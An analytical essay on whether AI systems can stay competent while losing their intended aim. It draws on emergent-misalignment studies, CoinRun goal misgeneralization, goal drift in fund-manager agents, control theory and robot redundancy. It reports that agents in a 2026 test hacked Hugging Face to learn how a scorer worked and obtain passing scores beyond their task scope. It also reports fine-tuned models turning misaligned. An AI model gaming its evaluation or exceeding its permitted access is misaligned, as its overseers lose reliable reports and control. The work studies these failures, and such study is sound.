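To find out whether abilities and values fail together, researchers have to measure both in the same altered model. Many studies of emergent misalignment partly do this by having a second model rate each answer for coherence as well as alignment. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is reasonably coherent, which separates competent but misaligned answers from incoherent ones.

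Turner and colleagues' model with 14 billion weights gave coherent answers 99% of the time and misaligned answers 40% of the time. If we count each answer as one trial and treat coherence as a proxy for competence, F is 0.99 and S is 1 − 0.40/0.99, or about 0.60. The table gives F and S for other cases of training, worked out in the same way.

| Training | F | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 14 billion weights, on narrow harmful data | 0.99 | 0.60 | Abilities outlast values |
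| DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, stopped at step 8 | Most of the task learned | No clear loss | Both survive, as far as the tests go |
| GPT-4o on correct advice | Not counted | Close to 1 | Values survive |
| GPT-4o briefly on harmless text by people | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Both slip |
| Two models on unsafe replies after safe ones | Not measured | Falls | Cannot tell |
| OLMo-1B, changing only its largest weights | Close to 0 | Undefined | Abilities fail |

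The third row has no figure for F because Wang and colleagues discarded incoherent answers and generated new ones. The fourth row also comes from their work. After five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people, GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and mildly misaligned at the same time. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. So a model's values can get worse without malicious training data, though much less than they do after training on bad advice.

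The last row comes from Subramanian and colleagues, who trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B. The model's accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights instead raised accuracy to 64%. Fine-tuning usually leaves abilities intact, but evidently this depends on which weights it changes.

Coherence is weak evidence of competence, however, because a model could write fluent paragraphs after losing most of its knowledge of chemistry. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the usual measurements do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's own benchmark, EMERGE, measures capability alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and compares each altered model with the original.

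Domingues and colleagues applied it to eight open models and 13 sets of harmful training data. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. Changing a model's values therefore required the bad answers, not just fine-tuning on the same subject. The researchers also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, which a single value of S would not show.

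Hallucination, one of their eight kinds of misbehaviour, is stating something false as if it were true. It is hard to assign to either F or S, because a fine-tuned model that gives the wrong dose for a medicine may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer give it to the user. Asking for the dose in another way, such as in an exam question, could help to tell which.

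## Can a system stay competent in a new situation and lose its aim?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, but a system can also end up pursuing the wrong aim without being altered, as the thermostat behind the closed door did. AI researchers have produced similar failures on purpose by training an agent in places where two goals call for the same behaviour, then moving it somewhere they call for different behaviour.

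### How training leaves a goal open

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Suppose a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward in every maze, so the mouse could learn either goal. Which one it learns depends on other things, such as which is easier for its network to learn.

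Including a few training mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not teach the mouse to seek the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training that comes close to the best possible average score without necessarily reaching it. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and no maze is worth more than one point. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can produce this mouse. In mazes where the cheese is away from the corner 95% of the time and ignoring it loses more than 0.8 points, the same mouse falls short by more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 points on average, although it runs to the corner as well as ever. The proof shows that training can produce such a mouse, but not how often it will.

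*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training environments that are ambiguous between two goals. This kind of competent pursuit of the wrong aim is usually called goal misgeneralization. If we take the intended goal as the original, F is high and S is low.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned ten points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin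 and carried on to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from misspecification, in which the designer writes down the wrong reward. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained with, unlike the boat that looped in the harbour, which scored highly on its reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the difference.

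The agent had practised on many computer-generated layouts, and its abilities carried over to new ones, so a general lack of variety was not the cause either. But the coin was at the end of the level in every layout it trained on. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

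Teaching the intended goal took more variety in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed to teach the intended goal therefore depends on the environment.

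Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When they watched the agent play, they saw it reach the right-hand wall and keep jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

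Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was aiming for it or just going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. But the network's "critic", the part that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Those values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Anyone who had inspected the critic to learn the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

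Like the litter robot, this agent may never have had the intended aim, and may simply have been going right from the start.

### Goals that nobody chose

Sometimes the substitute goal is a step towards the real one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so every key was useful. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

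In other cases the substitute aim depends on which features the network happens to favour. One agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two in succession. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object it reached first.

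Nothing in the training determined these choices, so they could have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two scores. An object one point ahead of another should win 73% of the time. Scores worked out from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects that no one had trained them to rank.

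In these mazes, agents tended to follow shape more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the gem, so there seems to be no simple rule about which feature an agent follows. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second target shared no features with the first. These results come from small networks in toy mazes, though, and language models may behave differently.

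Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the substitute goal in advance. A second program chooses training levels by looking for the highest regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes with the cheese far from the corner, so the program gives the mouse more of those. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also score within ε of the best under any mix of the available levels. Existing methods only approximate this training, and in experiments they were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced an agent with the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that the reward is right in unusual levels, where designers may not know what they want.

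### Agents with their goal in writing

A language-model agent has an advantage over the mouse, because its operator can state the goal in words. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to the stated goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with standing instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agents also received news articles and staff emails that pressured them to pursue the other goal, but none ordered them to switch.

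The drift score measured how far the share of the budget put into the right stocks fell under pressure. An agent that put 80% into them without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

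*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 rounds of trading. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and could see its record of messages and trades. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. The written goal was the same in both versions, so a test that always started from a clean record would have overestimated S.

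Some of these failures are hard to assign to aim or ability. In one experiment, the agents had to favour low emissions for a while and then return to profit. Several recognized that the time had come and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the instructions said to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully elsewhere. It could also be poor portfolio management. Their score doesn't help to decide, since it is

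0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent that divided its money equally between right and wrong stocks would score 0.5, and so would one that left everything in cash.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They took part despite recognizing that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, so they didn't fail for lack of competence. But they may not have lost their aim either, since they may have been pursuing a passing score all along.

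### The car that meets something new

A commenter on *The paradox of robustness* argued that this sort of failure arises because designers know only part of what people want. Let U be what people want from a self-driving car in every possible situation. The programmers know only U′, the part of U that covers familiar situations, such as a choice between hitting a lamppost and not hitting it. U′ is all the car needs as long as it meets only familiar situations.

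Outside familiar situations, the car could recognize the problem and shut down, fail to pursue anything coherently, or pursue some extrapolation of U′. The first two make it brittle, because it stops or acts incoherently whenever things are slightly unusual. The third keeps it competent but relies on a guess. The guess is often good when the situation is close to familiar ones. For example, a car that has learned not to hit lampposts, walls or other cars may generalize to not hitting anything, including a fallen tree. The commenter warned that in very unfamiliar situations the result could be a "traffic light maximizer", presumably a car that maximizes something that merely went along with good driving.

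The earlier condition for when competence is worth having applies here. If a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth −99 and stopping is worth 0, the car should act on its guess only if the guess is more than 99% likely to be right. In the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping could kill someone, even a doubtful guess might be better than stopping.

The argument explains why function and specification can diverge without any fault in the machinery. But it assumes that the missing information about U is unavailable, and in practice the car could sometimes ask. Armstrong and colleagues built a CoinRun agent that looked at 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. It received no rewards there, but it came up with two hypotheses about what to pursue, in effect the coin and the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between two pictures, which gave the agent one bit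 of information. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A more cautious version, which never asked and pursued the average of the two, got it in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, so others may find the result hard to check, and the test was limited to one new version of one game.

Asking also takes time that a moving car may not have. Both asking and stopping depend on the car detecting that its situation is unfamiliar. The original CoinRun agent showed no sign of detecting this when it ran past the coin.

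Hand-coded programs can fail in a way that doesn't fit the commenter's list very well. The maze program mentioned earlier follows the wall on its right. If that wall connects to the exit, the program eventually gets there. In a maze with a loop, however, the wall may belong to a detached block. The program then circles the block and returns to the same square, facing the same way. Because it has no memory, it repeats the circuit forever.

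The program doesn't shut down, and its behaviour is too regular to call incoherent. It also hasn't extrapolated a goal, because it never represented one. Most people would call this a failure of function, but someone could insist that the program is competently pursuing the wrong aim, namely walking along walls.

### Can anyone tell the two failures apart?

Langosco and colleagues suggest a test that compares two explanations of a system's path. Either the system is an agent heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule regardless of the outcome. They tried the test on constructed examples in a small grid, where the possible goals were the squares an agent could reach. One system kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. For another, which had memorized a single route and moved at random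 when it started elsewhere, the probability was 6.7%.

By this test, the wall-follower would presumably count as a device, because it leaves every square it reaches, while an agent heading for a square would stay there. The answer could change if the list of possible goals included walking round the block. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say which goals to include and what prior probability to give each. The calculations also become unmanageable in large environments.

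The choice of list matters because behaviour alone cannot settle the question, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They divide a system into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns a goal into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). The museum robot is enough to show the difficulty. Its choice of route could come from either of these lines:

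```
return the route with the max of utility(route)
return the route with the min of −utility(route)
```

Both lines give the courtyard route, and they will give the same route on any other map. In the first, the robot values speed and intact exhibits and plans perfectly, while in the second it values delays and breakages but always chooses the route that scores worst by those values. Observing more of the robot's behavior can't show which description is right. Moving the coin can separate two possible goals if we assume that the agent plans well, but without some such assumption about the planner, no new level will separate them.

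The same reasoning applies to any goal, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. So the CoinRun agent's goal might be the coin, even if its planner heads right wherever the coin is.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Other explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that always does what the system did, combined with a reward of zero for everything. A realistic account of a person's values and biases would take much longer to write down. These comparisons depend on the programming language, the same difficulty that arose with small edits to code. So Armstrong and Mindermann can claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

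They conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour can't supply. For many purposes such assumptions are easy to find. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share some of them.

The result matters when someone tries to serve the system's goal or improve its planner. If an engineer replaced "min" with "max" in the second line to fix the planning, the robot would start seeking out delays and breakages. The result matters less for predicting an unchanged system, because both versions of the robot would deliver the same parcels and break the same exhibits.

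### Using more than the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only evidence from behaviour, and a commenter on Mikulik's note pointed out that people usually have other evidence too. For example, they can check whether the last line of the museum robot's code contains "max" or "min".

Researchers can reword a language model's instructions, as Menon and colleagues did for the fund manager. GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to its goal until the instructions explicitly told it to use the entire budget, including stocks it already held. Then it did so consistently. It evidently could sell the old stocks, and the vaguer wording caused at least part of the failure. Evidence from inside a network can also help, but the CoinRun critic shows the risk of relying on one component.

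Another commenter on Mikulik's note proposed a way to measure competence. One would infer, from the system's behaviour in the new situation, which reward function it now seems to be pursuing, then train a fresh system on that reward function until it does as well as the original. The number of training steps needed measures how much ability the original system kept.

Suppose a fresh system needed 50 million training steps to match the CoinRun agent at reaching the right-hand end, but only 1,000 to match the wall-follower at circling its block. The CoinRun agent would then rate as far more competent, which seems right. This would also answer the objection that the wall-follower is good at walking along walls, since matching it takes so little training. Measuring robustness in specification would require a separate comparison between the inferred goal and the intended one.

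The number of training steps would depend on the training method, so comparisons would be fair only if every fresh system learned in the same way. A more serious problem is that Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to the first step, inferring the goal. If the inferred goal were "do whatever the system did", a broken robot's twitching could count as a skill, because a fresh system might need a long time to learn to copy a complicated pattern of twitches. To avoid this, someone would have to restrict the possible goals beforehand, for example to places the robot might be trying to reach.

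## Must more of one robustness mean less of the other?

The CoinRun agent and the retrained GPT-4o kept their abilities but not the intended aim. The strongest reading of the paradox requires that strengthening one kind of robustness weakens the other, and neither case shows this.

Such a trade-off could arise in several ways. A more reliable system might act on wrong aims that its breakdowns used to hide, or its protections might weaken the checks that kept it accurate. Values that survive damage might be harder to read. Control engineers have also proved that some systems can only move their weaknesses from one place to another.

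### A reliable planner acts on wrong aims

Suppose a company runs a million of the museum robots. Over a year, each robot has a 1% chance of a fault in its planner and, independently, a 1% chance of a fault in its utility function. A robot with a faulty planner delivers nothing. One with a sound planner and a faulty utility function competently pursues the wrong aim. (This is simpler than the twelve-line program, where changing "max" to "min" in the planner reversed the aim.)

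The company then gives every robot three planners, which vote on the route. A robot now breaks only if at least two of its three planners are faulty, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%.

| Per million robots | One planner | Three planners |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 980,100 | 989,705 |
| Broken | 10,000 | 298 |
| Competent at the wrong aim | 9,900 | 9,997 |
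| Wrong aims as a share of all failures | 50% | 97% |

The share of robots that competently pursue the wrong aim rises from 0.990% to 0.9997%. The 97 extra cases come from 100 robots that have both faults. With one planner, all 100 stop, and nobody finds out what they would have done. With three planners, about 97 of them work well enough to act on their faulty utility functions.

But S, the probability that a competent robot has kept its aim, is 0.99 in both columns. The vote has made the robots more robust in function and no less robust in specification. It also seems worthwhile, since for every extra robot with the wrong aim, 99 more robots work as intended. If a broken robot does neither good nor harm, the company should forgo the vote only if a robot with the wrong aim does more than 99 times as much harm as an intact robot does good.

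The change in the mix of failures still matters to whoever investigates them. An engineer who has learned that about half of all failures are breakdowns, and who first checks whether the planner has stopped working, will now start in the wrong place 97% of the time.

This result depends on the faults being independent. Suppose instead that the only danger is a power surge, which hits one robot in 100 and damages both its utility function and one planner. With a single planner, every robot hit stops working, so F is 0.99 and S is 1. With three planners, the two undamaged ones outvote the damaged one, and every robot hit keeps working with the wrong aim, so F rises to 1 and S falls to 0.99. The total number of failures is the same, but they are now all wrong aims instead of breakdowns. This is a trade-off, and it arises because the surge that damaged a single-planner robot's utility function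 also stopped the robot from acting on it.

If the surge damaged all three planners at once, the vote would not help, just as the second flight computer did not help on the Ariane 5.

### Protection that weakens the checks

Another possible mechanism comes from Frank's model of the receptor and its buffer, in which protecting the whole lets the parts get worse. If the company accepted a 1% breakdown rate, it could fit three cheap planners that each fail 5.9% of the time, because the vote brings the rate back down to 1%. The robot would break down no more often than before, even though each planner would fail almost six times as often as the original.

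Averaging has the same effect. *Evolution of Robustness and Cellular Stochasticity of Gene Expression* gives the rule for a system that averages n independent inputs. If each input has a variance of σ², the average has a variance of σ²/n, so a system with twice as many inputs can tolerate twice the variance in each. A thermostat that averages four sensors, each typically wrong by two degrees, is as accurate as one with a single sensor that is typically wrong by one degree. (Averaging doesn't help if all four sensors read high.)

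Frank also applies the idea to cancer. Our cells have brakes on cell division, and damaged cells often kill themselves before they can form a tumour. If evolution added another such protection, losing one of the brakes would matter less, so natural selection would do less to preserve them. The brakes might decay because harmful mutations accumulated, or because selection favoured versions that used fewer resources. Frank expects such selection to matter more in general, because mutation is a relatively weak force.

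None of this involves a change of aim. Buffering can harm specification only if failures of function were what kept the aim accurate. That could easily happen in the museums. Suppose the staff check line 8, which holds the robot's values, only when a robot breaks down and goes to the workshop. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down each month, a faulty utility function stays in service for 100 months on average before anyone sees it. If three planners cut the chance to 0.0298% a month, the average rises to about 3,400 months, or 280 years. Wrong aims would then build up among the robots, and S would fall year by year, even though nobody had touched the utility functions.

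The remedy is to check line 8 on a schedule, which takes little work for a robot whose values fit on one line. The trade-off is real, but people can avoid it if they notice that the breakdowns had been prompting the inspections.

It is less clear whether anything similar happens inside neural networks. In *The evolutionary paradox of robustness, genome overwiring, and analogies with deep learning*, Frank asks whether there are links between layered genetic networks and deep neural networks. He also suggests that other systems built by incremental trial and error, such as human institutions, may end up with layers of correction on top of sloppier parts. AI developers often work by trial and error too, though unlike evolution they can throw a design away and start again.

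### Easy to read or hard to break

The museum robot protects exhibits only because of a single number, the 50 on line 8. An inspector can check that number quickly, but one bad edit can erase it.

Now imagine a robot that has 1,000 small rules instead of that one number. Each rule takes 0.05 off a route's score for every exhibit broken, so together they have the same effect as the 50. This robot's values are much harder to destroy by accident, because losing one rule lowers the total by only 0.1%. The robot takes the courtyard whenever the total is above 20, so it could lose 599 rules without changing its route.

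They are also much harder to check. An inspector has to find all 1,000 rules and add them up, and watching the robot won't help, because a robot with 401 rules left takes the same route as a new one. Checking is harder still if the rules do other jobs. If a rule about glass cabinets also affects the robot's speed and its choice of doors, the inspector can't tell from any single rule how much the robot cares about exhibits.

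Whitacre describes a similar contrast between planned and evolved systems. Planners usually give each part one job and remove overlaps, which makes cause and effect easier to follow. In a biological network, one part contributes to several functions and several parts contribute to the same function, so nobody can tell whether a connection matters by looking at it alone.

Whitacre's model of agents and tasks shows why such a network is both robust and hard to understand. Each agent can do two kinds of task, but only one at a time. In a museum, for example, the guards can also sell tickets, and the ticket sellers can also run the cloakroom. When a coach party arrives with 50 coats, a ticket seller moves to the cloakroom and a spare guard takes the ticket seller's place. The spare guard helps the cloakroom cope, even though guards can't work there. If each worker could do only one job, the cloakroom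 would need spare staff of its own. But a manager who looked only at the cloakroom would not see that dismissing a guard could make the queue for coats longer.

Trained networks seem to lie somewhere between the two robots. Removing a single layer usually did little damage to the models that Lad and colleagues studied. But misalignment in GPT-4o was concentrated enough that OpenAI's researchers could find a single "toxic persona" feature and use it to raise or suppress the misalignment.

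We can avoid this trade-off when the values can be written down. Three copies of line 8 are as easy to read as one, and a vote among them still gives the right result if any single copy is damaged. Whitacre notes that planned systems usually get their robustness this way, from redundancy that is predictable and easy to control. Overlap between parts with different jobs makes values hard to read, and plain copies don't overlap in that sense.

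A neural network has no line 8 to copy. Its developer can save a second copy of all the weights and compare the two files bit by bit, which would catch any accidental change. But a match shows only that the values are unchanged and doesn't reveal what they are. The comparison is also no use after fine-tuning, which is meant to change the weights.

A value can be stable even if people can't read it, so legibility is different from robustness in specification. Legibility matters because it lets people find and correct a value that has gone wrong.

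### Fragility that only moves

The nearest thing to a law of unavoidable trade-offs comes from feedback control. Suppose a heater adjusts its output smoothly to hold a room at 20 °C. Disturbances arrive at different frequencies, from the slow cycle of day and night to people opening and closing a door. Let A(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. If A is 0.1, the room feels a tenth of the disturbance, and if A is 2, feedback has doubled it. (Engineers call this the sensitivity and usually write it |S|.)

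Bode's integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, states that

∫ ln A(ω) dω = 0,

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them, so every reduction has to be repaid somewhere else. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

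For example, cutting A to 0.1 over a band of frequencies of width 1 contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30. Offsetting this evenly over a band of width 10 requires ln A = 0.23, so disturbances in that band grow by a factor of 1.26. If only a band of width 2 is available, the factor is 3.16.

The theorem has conditions. The system must be linear, with one input and one output, and its behaviour must not change over time. In the form given by Chen, in *Control Essentials*, it must also be stable both with and without feedback, and the loop's response must die away quickly at high frequencies, at least as fast as 1/ω². The last condition makes a large difference. A simple loop whose response dies away only as 1/ω can have

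A(ω) = √[(1 + ω²)/(100 + ω²)].

This is 0.1 for very slow disturbances and stays below one at every frequency, so there is nothing to repay. A second delay of the same kind in the loop, perhaps because the radiator takes time to warm up, changes the formula to

A(ω) = (1 + ω²)/√[(10 − ω²)² + 4ω²].

The factor is still 0.1 for very slow disturbances, but it rises above 1 at a frequency of about 2.3 and peaks at 1.80 near 3.5. Disturbances around that frequency change so fast that the heat meant to correct one arrives during the next and makes it worse.

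Disturbances must be amplified more if the system would run away without feedback. *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem* (Chen, 2023) gives conditions under which the integral then equals π times the sum of the unstable poles, which measure how fast the system runs away. With one such pole at 1, the part of the integral over the band of width 10 in the heater example would have to be 2.30 + 3.14 = 5.44, and disturbances there would grow by a factor of 1.72 instead of 1.26. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) complained that control engineers had given too little attention to such limits.

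A related limit applies to balancing a stick upright on one hand. Caltech's *Universal laws and architectures*, a set of lecture slides, shows that the least fragility a person can achieve grows with their reaction delay and shrinks with the square root of the stick's length, so a stick a quarter as long is twice as hard to balance by this measure. The limit holds for every possible controller.

### Firebreaks in the wrong place

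Optimization can also concentrate a system's weaknesses in places its designer overlooked. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle model a forest on a 32 × 32 grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, and the yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. If the trees are planted at random, the yield rises with density up to a point and then collapses, because at high density almost every tree is connected to almost every other. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better, with yields above 0.9, by leaving empty strips as firebreaks, mostly in the dangerous areas.

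Carlson and Doyle call the result highly optimized tolerance. Such a system performs very well against the hazards it was designed for but is extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. One tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through, whereas one more tree in a randomly planted forest makes little difference.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a smaller forest has 100 plots and 95% of sparks land in its dry western half. One forester divides the west into ten blocks of five plots and leaves the east as a single block of 50. Another uses about as many firebreaks to divide the whole forest into ten blocks of ten.

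| Average number of plots lost | Firebreaks mostly in the west | Equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of sparks land in the west | 7.25 | 10 |
| Sparks land evenly | 27.5 | 10 |

The specialized plan is better as long as the forester is right about where the sparks land, but almost three times as bad if they start to land evenly.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) found in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that a forester need not give up much yield to avoid this. They first worked out the best design for a forester who cares only about average yield. In that design, the area of a block is proportional to the spark rate to the power of −2/3, so blocks are a quarter as large where sparks are eight times as common. Areas where sparks are rare have huge blocks, and occasionally one of them burns.

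They then replaced plain yield with the utility function

u = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the share of the forest lost. When α is 1, losing half the forest is five times as bad as losing a tenth. When α is −3, it is about 19 times as bad, and losing everything is infinitely bad. On a 128 × 128 grid, this more cautious forester had an average yield of 0.900, compared with 0.904 for the design that maximized yield. With α at −5, the yield was 0.888. A loss of less than 2% in yield was enough to make disasters rare and total loss impossible.

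Newman and colleagues conjecture that the cautious design would also cope better with gaps in firebreaks and misplaced sparks, since its largest blocks are smaller. They warn that caution could reduce performance more in other models.

Both sides of each of these trade-offs concern function. Bode's integral describes a trade-off between resisting disturbances at some frequencies and resisting them at others, whatever temperature the room is meant to have. In the forest model, the trade-off is between robustness to expected fires and robustness to unexpected ones, and the forester wants timber throughout. These results are analogies for the paradox's trade-off between function and specification, but they don't prove that it exists.

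The forest is at least a useful analogy for training. Training on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the end was like placing firebreaks mostly in the west. Moving the coin in a small share of the levels helped a great deal. That result is closer to the case of Newman and colleagues' forester, whose caution required little sacrifice, than to Bode's strict tradeoff.

### Changes aimed at something else

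A commenter on *The paradox of robustness* offered a simpler explanation for the pattern described in the post. A change that isn't aimed at a property is about as likely to raise it as to lower it. Work on robustness in function will therefore sometimes reduce robustness in specification, even if no law connects the two.

"About as likely" is probably too optimistic when the property is already close to what was intended. If a thermostat's dial is at exactly the desired 20 degrees, any knock that moves it makes the setting worse, whereas at 23 a small knock is about as likely to bring it closer to 20 as to push it further away. So a developer who has carefully tuned a model's values should expect careless changes to make them worse on average. Many changes, such as padding the thermostat's casing, don't affect the other property at all.

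Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, described the practical problem in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements with a single set of weights, including safety, speed and the ability to speak many languages. Shah said that a change meant to improve one has "random downstream knock-on effects" on others. If a change had a 1% chance of harming each of 100 requirements, independently, the chance of harming at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Most changes would therefore feel like trade-offs to the people making them, though the requirement harmed would vary from one change to the next.

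Shah also thinks that capability grows fairly predictably from one model to the next, but that a model's tendency to do bad things could change a lot because it depends on small details of the later stages of training. If he is right, a developer can't infer a new model's S from the last model's, even when F has followed the expected trend. DeepMind tests for some kinds of harmful behaviour before every launch.

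The commenter's explanation implies different results than a necessary trade-off would. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes, and each is equally likely to raise or lower F and, independently, to raise or lower S. About 25 of them will raise both. If the trade-off were necessary, none would. A developer who measures both can keep those 25, but one who measures only F will adopt the roughly 50 changes that raise it, including about 25 that lower S, and may come to believe that making a system more reliable always weakens its values.

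A developer may eventually run out of changes that improve both F and S, though. After that, any further gain in one reduces the other. The Caltech slides describe a similar tradeoff between robustness and efficiency. Engineers would like both and can at best expect one, but many real systems have neither, so both can be improved before any limit is reached. Making a system more complex can sometimes move the limit itself. In the slides' account of glycolysis, the cell's main route for breaking down sugar, simple enzymes leave the process too fragile, while more complex ones can make it reasonably robust.

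### Three copies of the values

More of one kind of robustness need not mean less of the other, because a single change can raise both. The museum robots are an example. After giving each robot three planners, the company can also give it three copies of the utility function and let them vote in the same way. The chance that the vote produces the wrong values is 0.0298%, the same as for the planners.

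| | F | S | Broken | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.990% |
| Three planners | 0.9997 | 0.99 | 0.03% | 0.9997% |
| Three of each | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Compared with the original robot, F and S have both risen, and the total failure rate has fallen from 1.99% to 0.06%.

The company gets both kinds of robustness by adding parts, so in principle a fixed limit on parts would bring the trade-off back. If each robot has room for only four modules, the company has to choose between three planners with one utility function and one planner with three utility functions, and switching from one design to the other raises one kind of robustness and lowers the other. But values written as code are usually short. In the earlier example of an agent with 10,000 lines, 20 of which define the utility function, two more copies of the utility function would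 take 40 lines, while two more copies of the rest would take 19,960. A company that has room to protect the planner almost certainly has room to protect the values too.

The program that counts the votes needs protecting too. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing, it will cause more failures than the planners do, and adding more copies of the planner will hardly help.

Copies also preserve whatever the original contained, including its errors. Three copies of the code with the flipped sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment would all have had the wrong sign, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected it.

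### Where a trade-off remains

None of the four mechanisms makes a trade-off between robustness in function and robustness in specification necessary, but some can produce one. If some robots have faults in both their values and their planner, a more reliable planner always lets more of the existing wrong aims take effect. It lowers S only when the two faults tend to occur together, as they did in the power surge. Buffering lowers S when people relied on breakdowns as the signal to check the values. Spreading values over many overlapping parts makes them harder to read, but an explicit value can be copied instead. Bode's integral is a strict law, but it contains no term for aims.

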